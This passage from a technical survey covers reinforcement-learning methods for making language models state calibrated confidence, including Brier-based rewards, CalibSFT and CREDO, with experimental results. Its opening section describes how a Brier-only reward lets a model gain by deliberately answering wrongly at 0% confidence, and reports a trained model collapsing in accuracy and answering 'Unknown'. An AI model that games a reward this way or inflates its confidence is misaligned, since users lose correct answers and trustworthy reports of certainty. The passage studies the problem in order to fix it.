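If the reward is the Brier term alone, a model scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% than by honestly attempting any question it is unsure of. If the reward also includes correctness and the Brier term has double weight, the deliberate error scores higher whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. In general, if the Brier term has weight k and the chance of being right is p, an honest model's expected reward is p − k × p(1 − p), which is never negative when k is at most 1.

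Tan and colleagues saw both problems when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they used the Brier term alone, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero. When they doubled the term's weight, accuracy held up on one set of mathematical problems and collapsed on another. The doubled weight also lowered accuracy on questions about documents, some of which the researchers had removed. The model got 53% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness alone, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the normal weight, accuracy on these questions was about the same as after training on correctness alone.

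Damani and colleagues' reward is also related to the tests described earlier, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Suppose a model states a confidence of c, and a program counts its answer on every test with a threshold t below c. Adding up the results over all these tests, with weight 2(1 − t), gives

right answer: integral from 0 to c of 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −(integral from 0 to c of 2t dt) = −c²

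These are exactly the rewards described above. Tan and colleagues proved that, apart from added constants, every reward that makes both honesty and best effort optimal is a weighted sum of this kind. The weights determine how heavily the reward penalizes each mistake, so a developer can choose to penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse.

### Conflict between accuracy and calibration

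The proof describes the optimum for a fully trained model. Training approaches that optimum in small steps, during which the two parts of the reward may conflict. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* gives a proof of such a conflict. If a model states higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones, making right answers more frequent also raises its average confidence. When the model is already overconfident, the calibration term pushes that average down, which works against making right answers more frequent. However, this proof treats accuracy as fixed in the calibration term, although higher accuracy would itself reduce overconfidence.

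Results differ on how much the combined reward affects accuracy. Four groups used it to train Qwen3-8B and tested the model on mathematics. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, accuracy changed by about +1, −1, −2 and −4 points. The four-point drop comes from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, and it shrinks to less than one point if the comparison model also has to state its confidence. Lee and Lee found a drop of one point for Qwen3-8B but seven for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The effect evidently depends on details of the training as well as on the reward.

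*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proposes a correctness reward that applies only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward that applies only to the tokens of the stated confidence. The target confidence is a mixture of whether this answer was right and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. The method had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the combined reward.

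Its calibration reward is the negative distance between the stated probability and the target. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the mixture is half and half. The target is then 85% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one. Stating 70% gives an average distance of 0.21, while stating 85% gives 0.15, so the reward encourages overconfidence. With squared distance, the best probability to state would be 70%.

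### Confidence stuck at a few values

Even a proper reward can't train a model to state confidence values that it never produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled replies from versions of Qwen3, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 before any training on confidence. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies, and often gave the few high values it used most for wrong answers too. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly in the tests described earlier.

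Reinforcement learning works on replies that the model generates. If the model chooses a certain confidence figure with probability π, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that figure's score is

π × (reward for this figure − average reward)

Suppose a model answers 30% of a group of hard questions correctly but nearly always states 95% confidence. It would get a much higher reward for stating 30%, but if it does so in only one of every 1,000 replies, the slope of the expected reward is tiny. With eight attempts per question, the chance that the model states 30% in at least one of them is less than 1%.

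The combined reward improved the calibration of Qwen3-8B, but mostly by shifting probability among a few commonly stated confidence values. Accuracy was 39% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while the average stated confidence was only 10% lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a supervised fine-tuning stage, called CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of the answers to a question are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones, so the average is still 60%. They then select training examples so that every target is equally common. The model learns the confidence figures from all the answers but the reasoning only from the right ones.

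| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 59.3% | 45.4% |
| Reward for correctness | 0.315 | 0.515 | 64.2% | 43.9% |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.145 | 0.312 | 65.3% | 44.0% |
| CalibSFT, then correctness and Brier | 0.086 | 0.182 | 67.2% | 45.7% |

The reinforcement learning used only mathematical problems, so the results for other subjects test whether calibration carries over. It does so only partly, since an ECE of 0.182 is much better than 0.515 but still about twice the error on mathematics. Lee and Lee found a similar limit with a method that also asks the model to rate its confidence in its reasoning. Their ECE for the same model was 0.15 on mathematics and 0.17 on other subjects.

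These experiments used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may state their confidence more accurately or less so.

### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that writing the confidence as text causes much of the trouble. The model samples the figure at random, which adds noise. If it should state 70% but states 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its average is right, but its expected Brier score is worse by 0.01. Sampling a token also breaks the chain of calculations used to work out how to change the network during training. The training program then has only a score for the sampled figure, with no indication of whether a higher or lower figure would have been better.

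The probabilities a model assigns to the confidence figures it could state contain more information than the single figure it writes. Fan and colleagues averaged each model's possible figures, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling one. For Qwen3-8B after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, this raised the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one from 78% to 86%, again counting ties as half. The ECE barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192. Averaging therefore made the figures better at ranking answers but left them too high.

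Their own method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, for confidence. The model writes its answer and a short analysis of how sure it is, and the program then reads

confidence = p(H) / (p(H) + p(L))

This confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so the training program can calculate exactly how to reduce the squared gap between the confidence and its target. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer for correctness, with extra weight on attempts whose result differed most from the confidence.

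On mathematics, CREDO had an ECE of 0.094 and an accuracy of 75% in one run, while the combined reward averaged an ECE of 0.159 and an accuracy of 68% over three runs. When the researchers trained models on computer code and tested them on mathematics, the ECE was 0.117 for CREDO, 0.170 for the combined reward and 0.335 for correctness alone.

Finer-grained confidence figures are also more useful to someone who wants to accept only answers above a certain confidence. On mathematics, CREDO's figures allowed 372 thresholds, while those of the other trained models allowed 15 to 22. On code, the method with separate rewards gave its highest figure to half of all answers, so no threshold could pick out the top tenth. Among the half of the mathematical answers with the highest confidence for each model, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.8% for the next best method.

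CREDO's confidence is a token probability rather than a statement in the ordinary sense. Developers have trained it to match the chance that the answer is right, much as Lin and colleagues trained the probability of "true" in 2022. Users of a commercial model would see it only if the company chose to display it.
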